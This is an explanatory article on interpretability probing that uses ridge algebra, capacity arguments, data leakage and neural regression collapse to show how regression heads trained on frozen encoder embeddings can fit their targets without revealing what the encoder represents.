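# Why a Regression Head Trained on Frozen Embeddings Can Learn the Target Instead of Revealing the Representation, and How to Detect It

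## What a head trained on frozen embeddings is meant to show

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence, an image or a sound recording, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers pretrain the encoder on a large body of data, often without a particular use in mind. A text encoder, for example, may learn by filling in missing words in billions of sentences. Text embeddings commonly have 768 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the encoder has picked up a given property of the text, such as how polite it is.

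Researchers usually test indirectly whether an encoder represents a property. They freeze the encoder, holding all its weights fixed, and compute an embedding for every input in a labelled dataset. Then they train a second, much smaller model, called the head, to predict a number or label, called the target, from each embedding. Researchers call the head a probe when they build it to measure something. If the head predicts well, they generally conclude that the encoder represents the property.

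Suppose a researcher has 500 short texts, each with an average human rating for politeness from 1 to 7. She has two pretrained encoders, A and B, and for comparison she adds a copy of A's architecture with random weights. She trains one head per encoder on 400 of the texts, tests the heads on the other 100, and finds that all three do about equally well. It is hard to say what she has learned about A and B, because the untrained encoder did about as well as they did.

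### Heads and scores

The simplest head is linear. Write h for the embedding of a text. The head computes

prediction = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that make the following sum as small as possible over the training texts:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the rating of text i. The first term is the squared error, and the second is an L2 penalty that keeps the weights small, where α sets the strength of the penalty. This is ridge regression. *Can pre-trained Deep Learning models predict groove ratings?* (2026) is a typical application. It fits this head, with α = 0.2, to embeddings of about 150 music tracks, and uses a linear head so that the score will reflect the embeddings rather than the capacity of a complex predictor.

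A head with one hidden layer puts an intermediate step between embedding and prediction:

prediction = v·g(Wh + c) + b

The matrix W and the constants c turn the embedding into a new list of numbers, g replaces the negative ones with zero, and v weights the results. This head can fit curves and interactions that a linear head cannot. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the classification version with 1,000 hidden units as its default. On a 768-number embedding, a linear head has 769 adjustable parameters and a head with 1,000 hidden units has 770,001. Both heads are small compared with a modern encoder, but each has more parameters than there are examples in a set of 400 labelled texts.

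For numerical targets the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − predictionᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − mean of y)²

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. A head can also score below 0. In a simulation of text ratings in *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses* (2026), an unpenalized linear regression on word counts scored −0.139. Scores have no lower limit, because a head that extrapolates badly can make errors far larger than the spread of the target. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for object positions, reports such extreme scores as −1.

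The held-out score, computed on examples not used to train the head, is the one that matters. When data is scarce, researchers often rotate which examples are held out. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) divides 2,859 concepts into ten groups and predicts the human ratings in each group with a head trained on the other nine.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two encoders directly, without the target and head that a head score requires. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. For each encoder, one centres the embeddings and takes the dot product for every pair of texts, which gives a table of how closely the encoder places the texts to one another. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Rotating all of one encoder's embeddings,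 or multiplying them all by the same constant, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. A linear head trained without a penalty gives the same predictions after such a stretch, because its weights can compensate, so two encoders can have identical head scores and still arrange the texts quite differently.

### Where the method came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies of word embeddings from 2015. In one of them, *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers with an L2 penalty on single word vectors in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, tense and other grammatical features. With 200-dimensional vectors, three of his five embedding methods averaged between 80.4 and 80.7 per cent, and the best method, which learned from grammatical dependencies, was ahead by less than two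 points. With ten-dimensional vectors, its lead grew to nearly ten points. The scores on the larger vectors had therefore hidden most of the difference between the methods.

The other study, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), used regression to predict facts about countries, such as income per head and fertility rate, from word vectors trained on news text. For countries absent from training, predicted values of numeric attributes were off by an average of 22 per cent of the length of the ranking, compared with 35 per cent for guessing the mean.

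A year later Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks. They fitted a linear classifier at many layers of a network without letting the classifiers influence the network itself. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94 per cent near the input to 31 per cent near the output. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and a probe does resemble a thermometer in that it doesn't alter what it measures. But a thermometer's scale is set in advance, whereas a probe learns its scale from the labels during the measurement.

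Belinkov defines such an experiment formally. An original model f, trained on an original dataset D_O, produces a representation f_l(x) of an input x at layer l. Researchers train and test a probing classifier g on a probing dataset D_P to map that representation to a property z. In the politeness case, f is the encoder, g is the head, z is the rating, and D_P is the 500 texts. The resulting score, which Belinkov writes as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), depends on all four arguments, although people tend to quote it as a fact about f alone.

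### The inference from score to representation

Spelled out for encoder A, the usual argument runs as follows.

1. The encoder's weights stayed fixed, so training the head put nothing new into the embeddings.
2. The head is small, so it can do little work of its own.
3. The head predicts politeness well on texts it has not seen.
4. The embeddings must therefore have supplied what the head needed. They contain politeness.
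5. The encoder represents politeness.

This argument is common, though rarely written out like this. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe the standard practice as training a linear probe and declaring a variable "represented" when R² is high. For example, *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) trains heads on frozen text embeddings to predict emotion scores, reaches a best R² of 0.677, and concludes that the encoders "are capable of capturing affective cues".

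Step 4 is the one that can fail. Freezing keeps the labels out of the encoder, but the head is still trained on them, so the score depends on both. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem, because a good result may reflect structure in the representation or the probe's own capacity to fit the target. Step 2 is supposed to rule out the second possibility by keeping the head small, but even a linear head is not always small enough. Kutluozen and colleagues used one to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide.

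The word "contain" is also a problem, because an embedding computed from a text cannot hold more information about its politeness than the text does. If the embedding preserves the whole text, it holds exactly as much, and in that sense the raw characters contain politeness too. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion in the savannah beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump has more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. People want to know whether an encoder has put the property into a convenient form, and convenience always depends on what reads the embedding, which here is a head already trained on 400 politeness examples.

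### Three things "the head learned the target" can mean

When critics object that a head "learned the target", they may have any of three things in mind.

The head may have memorised the training labels. If so, it acts something like a lookup table for the 400 texts, scoring close to 1 on them and no better than predicting the mean on any other text.

The head may instead have learned the rule that leads from text to rating, using the embedding only as a copy of the text. Suppose the embedding were just a reversible code for the words. A flexible enough head could still learn from the labels that "would you mind" raises the rating and "hurry up" lowers it. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if the embedding loses nothing of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task. The rule is real and works on new texts, but the encoder did not contribute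 to it.

The head may instead have used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the target in this data but is not the property in question. If the polite texts in the sample happen to be longer, a head can do well by tracking length. Gupta and colleagues found that their model predicted countries' international calling codes about as well as it predicted their fertility rates. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and codes beginning with 4 belong to Western and Northern Europe, so the model could predict them from the geographic information in the vectors. The same model did worse than guessing the mean on the countries' numeric ISO codes, which follow alphabetical order.

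A held-out test catches memorisation, but it doesn't catch a rule that the head itself learned, because that rule also works on the test texts. It also misses a shortcut if the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. The calling codes came from countries that the model had never seen in training.

A held-out test set cannot rule out even memorisation if it overlaps with the training set. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) has identical texts in more than one row of its sentence ratings, so it splits the data by text and not by row. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* keeps whole robot episodes together because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Overlap is hard to avoid in tasks that label single words, because common words appear on both sides of any split. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks, which give each word a random label,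 to measure how much a head can gain by memorising words.

### Two senses of "useful"

People also say that a good score shows that a representation is useful. This can mean that the embedding makes the task easy enough for a simple head to learn from few labels, or that the encoder relies on the predicted property to produce its own outputs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. For example, an encoder that fills in missing words might clearly encode politeness but make the same guesses without that information. A head's score can't show whether the model uses the information because, as Belinkov observes, researchers train the head separately from the original model, and the model's own task plays no part in the measurement. Belinkov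 also finds that the literature refers to the "quality", "readability" and "usability" of representations, often without defining these terms precisely, which makes it easy to confuse the information a representation holds with the information the model uses.

If a researcher only needs software that flags rude messages, all that matters is how easily a new head can learn the task from an encoder's embeddings, and she can use whichever encoder is cheapest to run. But to report that pretraining taught encoder A about politeness, she needs to know how much of the score came from pretraining and how much from training the head.

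### What could explain the tie

Say the held-out R² is 0.62 for encoder A, 0.60 for B and 0.58 for the untrained encoder. Such results do occur. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six pretrained encoders for brain recordings with an untrained copy of each. For half of them, the untrained copy matched or beat the pretrained one on sleep staging and emotion recognition.

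Some of the possible explanations have little to do with the encoders. On 100 test texts, an R² near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so a real difference of a few hundredths could easily go undetected. The ratings may also limit the score. If raters disagree so much that no predictor could exceed 0.65, three quite different encoders will all score just below that. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that an R² has no fixed meaning until one knows how well simple inputs already predict the target and how well the full input could predict it at best. In one of his experiments, changing the data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40 and the best attainable score from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe was still recovering about the same share of the predictable variance, even though its lower score looked like a sign of a worse representation.

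Alternatively, all three embeddings may preserve enough of the wording for a head to learn the rule from 400 ratings, or they may all encode text length, which the heads could use to predict the ratings. The explanation may also differ between encoders. Encoder A could have formed a direction for politeness during pretraining, while the head on the untrained encoder relies on a few words that predict the ratings, and their scores could still be within a few hundredths of each other.

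Looking inside the trained heads may not help. If they have hidden layers, those layers may well resemble one another, because all the heads were trained on the same 400 ratings. In neural regression collapse, an extreme form of this, a regression network's last hidden features tend to shrink to a subspace whose geometry the targets determine. A comparison of A and B by CKA has to use the frozen embeddings, which were not trained on the ratings.

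## How a regression head can fit almost any target

The head in the politeness study trains on 400 texts, and each embedding has 768 numbers. With no penalty, a linear head can reproduce all 400 training ratings exactly from the embeddings of encoder A, encoder B or the untrained copy. It could do so even if the ratings were assigned to the texts at random.

### The fitted values of a ridge head

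Put the n training embeddings in the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and the ratings in a vector y. To take care of the constant b, subtract each column's mean from X and the mean rating from y. Ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ, the strength of the penalty, takes the place of α. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI), one can also write this as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. Multiplying by X, and writing K for XXᵀ, gives the head's predictions on its own training texts:

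ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹y

K is the table of dot products between every pair of training embeddings, the same table that CKA compares. The encoder affects the fitted values only through K.

K has eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ with nonnegative eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ. The head reproduces a fraction μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) of the ratings' component along uⱼ. As λ goes to 0, that fraction goes to 1 wherever μⱼ is positive. If every eigenvalue is positive, ŷ therefore approaches y, whatever the encoder learned and whatever y measures. The eigenvalues are all positive when the n embeddings are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions. If the embeddings are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental linear dependences, n dimensions are also enough. Centring forces one eigenvalue to zero, but the centred ratings have no component in that direction, so ŷ still approaches y and n − 1 dimensions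 are enough.

When the embeddings have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training targets exactly. As *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) notes, ridge regression converges to the set with the smallest norm as the penalty λ goes to 0.

Statisticians call H = K(K + λI)⁻¹ the hat matrix, because it puts the hat on y. Its i-th diagonal entry is the amount by which the prediction for text i moves when the rating of text i goes up by one. The sum of these entries, the trace, is the head's effective degrees of freedom:

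trace(H) = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)

For least squares without a penalty, the trace equals the number of columns if they are linearly independent (*Degrees of Freedom*, 2023). Increasing the penalty lowers the trace continuously towards 0. In the politeness study with no penalty, the trace is 399 and the constant adds one more degree of freedom. The head then has as many degrees of freedom as there are ratings, so it has no error on the training texts.

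### Fitting pure noise

Suppose each embedding consists of random numbers drawn independently of its text, and the head is ordinary least squares with a constant, trained on 200 texts with 100-dimensional embeddings. The centred ratings lie in a 199-dimensional space, and fitting projects them onto a 100-dimensional subspace. Because that subspace is unrelated to the ratings, the projection keeps 100/199 of their squared length on average. This fraction is the training R², so its expected value for n texts and d dimensions is d/(n − 1), or about 0.50 here.

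*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives formulas for held-out error when one example is left out at a time. Each held-out error equals the example's training error divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, its diagonal entry in the hat matrix with the constant included. Leverages sum to d + 1, which is 101 here. If all 200 texts have equal leverage, each has 101/200, or 0.505, so every held-out error is 1/0.495 = 2.02 times the training error, and its square is 4.08 times as large. The mean squared training error is about 0.497 of the variance, so the mean squared held-out error is 2.03 times the variance, and R² is 1 − 2.03 = −1.03. Uneven leverage lowers the expected R² further.

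For equal leverage and no signal, the expected held-out R² simplifies to 1 − n²/((n − 1)(n − d − 1)). With 200 examples this gives:

| Dimensions | Expected training R² | Expected held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 50 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −1.03 |
| 150 | 0.75 | −3.10 |
| 190 | 0.95 | −21.3 |

A regression head trained on 500 texts with 768-dimensional embeddings has a training R² of exactly 1. If the embeddings are independent Gaussian noise, the exact fit with the smallest weights has a held-out R² of about −1.9. Training R² is therefore close to worthless as evidence about an encoder once the number of dimensions is a sizeable fraction of the number of texts, as it is in most probing studies with a few hundred labels.

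### The classification counterpart

A linear classifier has an easier job than a regression head, because it only has to put each example on the correct side of a plane. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling n points with two classes such a plane can produce. For points in general position in d dimensions, and a plane through the origin, the number is

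C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a compact version of the proof, which adds one point at a time. Every labelling that a plane can produce on the existing points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some plane that produces it passes through the new point, since a tiny shift of the plane then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a point removes one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) labellings extend in both ways, and C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1). The formula follows from this recurrence because a single point has two labellings.

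When n is at most d, the bracket contains all the binomial coefficients for n − 1. They sum to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so a plane can produce all 2ⁿ labellings. When n = 2d, the bracket contains exactly half of the coefficients, and by symmetry a plane can produce half of all labellings. A constant term adds one dimension, so a linear classifier on 768-number embeddings can match any labelling of 769 texts and half the labellings of 1,538. In high dimensions, the fraction of achievable labellings drops abruptly from nearly all to almost none as n passes 2d. Cover took 2d, or two random examples per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

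### Heads with a hidden layer

A linear head on a ten-number embedding has only eleven parameters and cannot memorise 400 ratings, but adding a hidden layer with one unit per text makes this possible. To construct such a head, one can pick a direction a along which all the embeddings h have different values a·h, and sort the texts by that value in increasing order. Each hidden unit computes max(0, a·h − threshold), with the k-th unit's threshold just below the k-th text's value. The k-th text then activates only the first k units, so one can choose the output weights in order, using the k-th weight to give the k-th text exactly its own rating without changing the predictions for earlier texts.

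So 400 hidden units can fit any 400 ratings, and a head with 1,000 has more than enough. The embedding could even be a single number, provided that no two texts share it. Gradient descent need not find this particular solution, but its existence shows that the architecture rules out very little. Memorising now requires only that the encoder give different texts different vectors, whatever their width, and even an untrained encoder usually does this.

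A hidden layer can fit interactions that may also carry over to new texts. For example, the head can raise the predicted rating for "please" in a question and lower it for "please" after a threat. An MLP's higher held-out score may therefore mean that the encoder stores the property in a curved or interacting form, or that the head learned the interaction from the ratings.

### What penalties, low rank and fewer examples do

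The L2 penalty multiplies the ratings' component along each direction by μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ), where μⱼ is that direction's eigenvalue. With λ = 10, the head keeps 99 per cent of the component along a direction with eigenvalue 1,000, but only 9 per cent along one with eigenvalue 1. Random labels spread evenly over all the directions, so the penalty removes much of the head's ability to fit them. It barely affects the fit to a real property that varies along the embedding's leading directions, but it suppresses the fit to one that the encoder stores in a direction with a small eigenvalue, even if the property is clearly encoded there.

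The same λ also regularizes different encoders by different amounts. Multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100, which is equivalent to dividing λ by 100. Two encoders tested at the same λ may therefore get heads with very different effective degrees of freedom. Matching the trace, or tuning λ for each encoder on data outside the test set, makes the comparison fairer.

Reducing the rank of the embeddings restricts the head more. If the head receives only the embeddings' r leading principal components, the directions in which they vary most, its expected training R² on pure noise drops to r/(n − 1). For ten components and 400 texts, that is 0.025. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured the effect on real embeddings. They trained linear classifiers on 5,000 photographs in ten classes after replacing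 40 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones, and tested them against correct labels. On 1,280-number embeddings from the image encoder EfficientNet-B0, the head trained on the full embeddings had room to fit the wrong labels and scored 49.0 per cent. With about 60 principal components it scored 85.0 per cent, close to the 88.8 per cent it reached with clean labels.

Random subspaces of matched size recovered 27 of those 36 points, so most of the gain came from having fewer directions. When both methods used a clean validation set, a well-tuned L2 penalty on all 1,280 embedding dimensions scored 85.9 per cent, slightly better than the 84.1 per cent from choosing the number of components. With clean labels, the full embedding was as good as any reduction, and restricting the head can also discard signal. In an MLP, the width of the hidden layer has a similar effect to rank. Hewitt and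 Liang found a ten-unit layer far more effective against memorising than dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

Using fewer examples makes the training labels easier to fit, since n moves closer to d or falls below it. Testing the resulting head on held-out texts can help distinguish an embedding that makes the target easy to predict from one that merely contains the necessary information. A head needs few ratings to use a single strong direction but many to learn a rule about wording. Hewitt and Liang cut their training data to a tenth and a hundredth based on a related idea, that general rules take fewer examples to learn than memorised ones.

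But a small sample can also make a head miss a property that the embedding encodes. By Tipton's formula, a least-squares head with 100 dimensions and 200 examples is expected to do worse than predicting the mean unless the embedding linearly explains about 51 per cent of the target's variance. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 10 per cent. Both figures assume equal leverage. Tipton also examined a published study that predicted personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use in 624 people, and found that ridge regression could have been expected to beat the mean but least squares could not. A poor held-out score may therefore result from the choice of head and the sample size.

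### Why a perfect fit does not carry over by itself

For a new text with embedding x, centred like the rest, the ridge head predicts

prediction(x) = mean rating + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the dot products of x with each training embedding. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training ratings, and the weights depend on how x relates to the training texts. If the embeddings are noise, these relations are accidental and so are the predictions.

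Cover made the same point for classifiers. He called a new point ambiguous if two planes that both separate the training set can put it in different classes. For random labels in high dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous when n = 2d, and about a third are when n = 4d. He deliberately left out the clustering of real examples by category, which makes prediction possible. Capacity explains why the training score can be high with any encoder. A good held-out score requires a connection between the test texts and the training texts, or between the test scores and the researcher's choices.

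### Related examples on both sides of the split

If a test text is an exact copy of training text i, its prediction is ŷᵢ, which approaches yᵢ as λ goes to 0. If a fifth of the test texts were copies with the same ratings, and the head predicted the mean for all the others, its held-out R² would be about 0.2 even if it had learned nothing about politeness. Near-copies have much the same effect. So do messages by one author in both the training and test sets, if the author's style shows in the embedding and the author's messages get similar ratings.

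*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) studied this with regression heads on frozen embeddings of 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The heads predicted each peptide's potency against the bacterium *E. coli*. Peptides come in families of similar sequences that tend to have similar potency, so a head can recognize the family and predict its average. To prevent this, the researchers linked peptides whose sequence identity passed 50 per cent, divided them into densely linked groups, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They then removed every training peptide that still had a link to a test peptide. The heads scored lower under this split than under a random one. They also scored lower than when a standard clustering tool formed the groups, since such tools can leave very similar sequences in different clusters.

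Several images of one patient can cause the same problem when they fall on both sides of the train-test split. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) trained two classifiers on frozen image features to detect leukaemia. Splitting by image gave AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.916, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Splitting by patient lowered them to 0.880 and 0.878. A drop of about 0.04 can change which of two encoders scores higher.

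Leakage can even push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of near-identical inputs with opposite labels. When a random split separated pairs between the training and test sets, a probe at one layer of a language model had an accuracy of 0.244. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56. The probe had evidently been giving each test input the label of its counterpart in the training set, which was always the wrong one.

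The remedy is to split by group, which requires deciding what counts as a group. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), questions about the same scientist form one group, even though no question appears twice. In *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN*, Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl (2026) train heads to predict properties of whole language models, many of which derive from a few shared base models. They put all models released by one organization in the same fold. For the politeness ratings, the researcher should probably split by author, and by conversation if the texts are replies to one another.

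### Choosing the layer on the test set

An encoder with twelve layers produces twelve embeddings of every text, and many papers report the result for the best one. If the researcher picks the best layer by its test score, the reported score is the maximum of twelve noisy numbers. Suppose all twelve layers are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.06, as for the 100 test texts in the politeness study. If the errors were independent, the best score would exceed the true value by about 0.10 on average. Because all the layers are tested on the same texts, their errors are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.9 the excess falls to about 0.03.

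For their brain-recording encoders, Jeon and colleagues chose each layer on a validation set, scored it once on the test set, and compared that score with the highest test score at any layer. The highest test score was greater by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on the test set reversed the conclusion about whether an earlier layer was better than the output layer.

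Other studies found a much smaller effect. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), taking the best of twelve layers added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of splits makes the choices and an outer round scores them. Its ordinary scores were 0.005 higher than the nested ones for one language model and 0.026 lower for another. The danger is greatest with a small test set and many candidates, and it extends to every setting that someone tunes by looking at the test score, including λ and the width of the hidden layer. Choosing these settings on a validation set avoids the problem with little extra work. Each group still has to stay on one side of the split, because in a leaky split the best-looking layer may be the one that makes twins easiest to match.

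### Embeddings that keep similar inputs close

A head can also score well on held-out data, even with a clean split, when the encoder has learned nothing. The embedding only has to keep similar inputs close together, and random projections do this.

Take a long vector of word counts q for each text, and multiply it by a matrix R with m rows of independent standard normal numbers:

z = Rq/√m

Every text goes through the same R. For two texts with vectors q and q′, the dot product z·z′ has an expected value of exactly q·q′ over random choices of R, and its variance is

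(‖q‖²‖q′‖² + (q·q′)²)/m

When two texts share no words and their vectors have length 1, the dot product after the projection has a standard deviation of 1/√m, or 0.036 when m = 768. Texts that share many words therefore still have a large dot product, and texts that share none have one close to zero. Pure-noise embeddings lack this property because each text gets a new random vector, even if it is a copy of another text.

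A ridge head's predictions depend on the embeddings only through dot products, so a head trained on the projected vectors behaves much like one trained on the word counts. For a new text containing "would you mind", the prediction depends more on the training texts that share the phrase, and their high ratings raise it.

Random networks with nonlinear units do something similar. As such a network gets wider, the dot products of its outputs approach a fixed similarity function of the inputs, called a kernel. Kutluozen and colleagues use this classical result to show that if the target is a function that can be built from the kernel, then with enough random units some linear head predicts it to any desired accuracy. This holds over the whole distribution of inputs, so the head is not just memorising the training examples. But the theorem only establishes that a good head exists, and finding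 it can still take many labels.

The approximation can also change the predictions more when the penalty is weak. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) bounds how far the predictions of two ridge heads can differ when they train on the same labels but with different kernels. The bound shrinks as the kernels get closer and grows as λ gets smaller. The kernels must give similar values both between new and training inputs and within the training set. Heads trained on two encoders that meet these conditions will make nearly the same predictions, even if one encoder is a random projection.

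## Why heads trained on different models end up alike

Heads trained on encoders A and B can have similar scores, predictions for individual texts and hidden-layer features. In each case, much of the similarity can come from the 400 ratings that both heads learned from.

Having similar scores is the weakest way in which two heads can be alike. R² combines a head's errors on all the test texts into one number, so it doesn't show which texts the head got wrong. If the heads trained on models A and B score 0.62 and 0.60, they may misjudge the same texts, or one may fail on sarcasm and the other on apologies. The researcher has to compare their predictions text by text to find out.

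### How much agreement the ratings force

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two heads' predictions on the same test texts, and y the ratings. Subtract the mean from each of these lists and scale it to length 1, so that the correlation between any two lists is their dot product. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the heads' correlations with the ratings. Each list of predictions then splits into a part along y and a part perpendicular to it:

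f₁ = ρ₁y + √(1 − ρ₁²) e₁

f₂ = ρ₂y + √(1 − ρ₂²) e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ have length 1 and are uncorrelated with the ratings. Multiplying the two lines gives

corr(f₁, f₂) = ρ₁ρ₂ + √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)) (e₁·e₂)

The dot product e₁·e₂ cannot be lower than −1, so

corr(f₁, f₂) ≥ ρ₁ρ₂ − √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

If both heads have the same correlation ρ with the ratings, this minimum is 2ρ² − 1.

| ρ² of both heads | Lowest possible correlation between them | Correlation if e₁·e₂ = 0 |
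|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A head's ρ² is the R² it would have after the best linear rescaling of its predictions, so ρ² is at least as large as the actual R². Using R² in the formula therefore gives a lower bound.

When both heads reach 0.95, their shared target alone guarantees a correlation of at least 0.90 between them, so a correlation of 0.93 is almost no evidence about the encoders. When both reach 0.55, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.10, and for the heads on A and B it is 0.22. If those two heads correlate at 0.9, something besides the test ratings must be responsible. The encoders may be alike, but the heads may also have learned the same easy cue, such as text length, or fitted the same noise in the 400 training ratings. For example, a rude text that someone rated 7 by mistake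 pulls both heads in the same direction.

### Residuals and predictions at a fixed rating

Correlating the residuals, y − f₁ and y − f₂, doesn't remove the target from the comparison, because both residuals contain the same label noise. Each rating is y = s + ε, where s is the part that the text determines and ε is noise from the people who happened to rate it. A residual is then (s − f) + ε, the head's own error plus the noise.

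Suppose the ratings have variance 1, of which 0.35 is noise, and both heads have an R² of 0.60. Each head's residuals then have variance 0.40, with 0.35 from noise and 0.05 from the head's own error. Even if the two heads' own errors are uncorrelated, the residuals correlate at 0.35/0.40, or 0.875.

It is more informative to compare the predictions at a fixed rating. Among the texts with a rating of about 5, the researcher can check whether both heads place the same ones higher. The rating can't explain such agreement, because it is the same for all of these texts. The quantity e₁·e₂ measures this over the whole test set, and statisticians call it the partial correlation of f₁ and f₂ given y:

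e₁·e₂ = (corr(f₁, f₂) − ρ₁ρ₂) / √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

The formula removes only the straight-line relation between predictions and ratings. Grouping the texts by rating and correlating the predictions within each group also works when the relation is curved.

A high partial correlation still doesn't show that the encoders are alike. If the two heads with unrelated errors from the earlier example also have errors uncorrelated with their own predictions, their predictions correlate at 0.92, and at 0.79 once the rating is fixed. Texts with the same noisy rating can differ in actual politeness, and both heads pick up some of that difference. Fixing the rating therefore removes the agreement that the ratings force but keeps everything that the heads learned in common from the texts. A head trained on plain word counts is a useful baseline. If it agrees with A's head at a fixed rating as closely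 as B's head does, the agreement doesn't require a pretrained encoder.

### What happens in the hidden layers

Heads with hidden layers also have internal features to compare. The best evidence on how a shared target shapes such features comes from networks that learn a regression task from start to finish. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied the last hidden layer of such networks, whose output is

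prediction = Wh + b

Here h is the vector of last-layer features and W has one row for each of the n targets. They say that neural regression collapse occurs when training brings the network towards three conditions:

1. The features lie in the subspace spanned by their own n leading principal components.
2. The features lie in the subspace spanned by the rows of W.
3. WWᵀ is proportional to Σ^½ − γ^½I, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the targets, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a constant between 0 and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

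WWᵀ contains the squared lengths of the rows of W and their dot products, so under the last condition the targets' covariance determines the rows' relative lengths and the angles between them. If the targets are uncorrelated, for example, the rows are perpendicular. With a single target, such as politeness, W has only one row, so the last condition imposes no constraint, but the other two still put all the features on a line.

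The experiments used six datasets. In three, a four-layer perceptron with 256 units per layer took a simulated robot's position and speed and learned to predict the forces that an expert controller applied to its joints. In the others, image networks predicted a driver's speed, a driver's speed and steering, or a person's age from a photograph. Collapse emerged on all six. A small amount of weight decay, an L2 penalty on all the network's weights, was enough to produce it, but it didn't emerge when Andriopoulos and colleagues set the penalty to zero. Two of the robot datasets had only 1,000 examples, which is close to the size of many probing sets, although training ran for at least a million passes through the data.

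To explain the result, they analysed a simplified model in which the features are free variables, so that training can put each example's feature vector anywhere. It minimises the squared error plus penalties on the size of W and of the features. Any part of a feature perpendicular to the rows of W adds to the penalty without changing the prediction, so the best solution has no such part. For a single target the solution is

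hᵢ = a(yᵢ − ȳ)e

where ȳ is the mean target, e is a unit vector in any direction, and a is a number that depends only on the penalties and the target's variance. The input appears nowhere in this formula. (If the penalties are too strong, all the features shrink to zero.) Without penalties, the perpendicular part costs nothing and can be anything, which fits the absence of collapse at zero weight decay.

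### Why collapsed heads have a CKA of 1

Suppose that heads trained on two different encoders both collapse in this way. Put the centred hidden features of one head in the rows of a matrix X and those of the other in Z. Linear CKA, in the form that *System identification of neural systems* (2023) uses, is

CKA(X, Z) = ‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Let t be the column of centred ratings. The collapsed features are X = a t eᵀ and Z = a′ t e′ᵀ, with e and e′ of length 1, and therefore

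‖ZᵀX‖ = aa′‖t‖², ‖XᵀX‖ = a²‖t‖², ‖ZᵀZ‖ = a′²‖t‖²

CKA(X, Z) = a²a′²‖t‖⁴ / (a²‖t‖² · a′²‖t‖²) = 1

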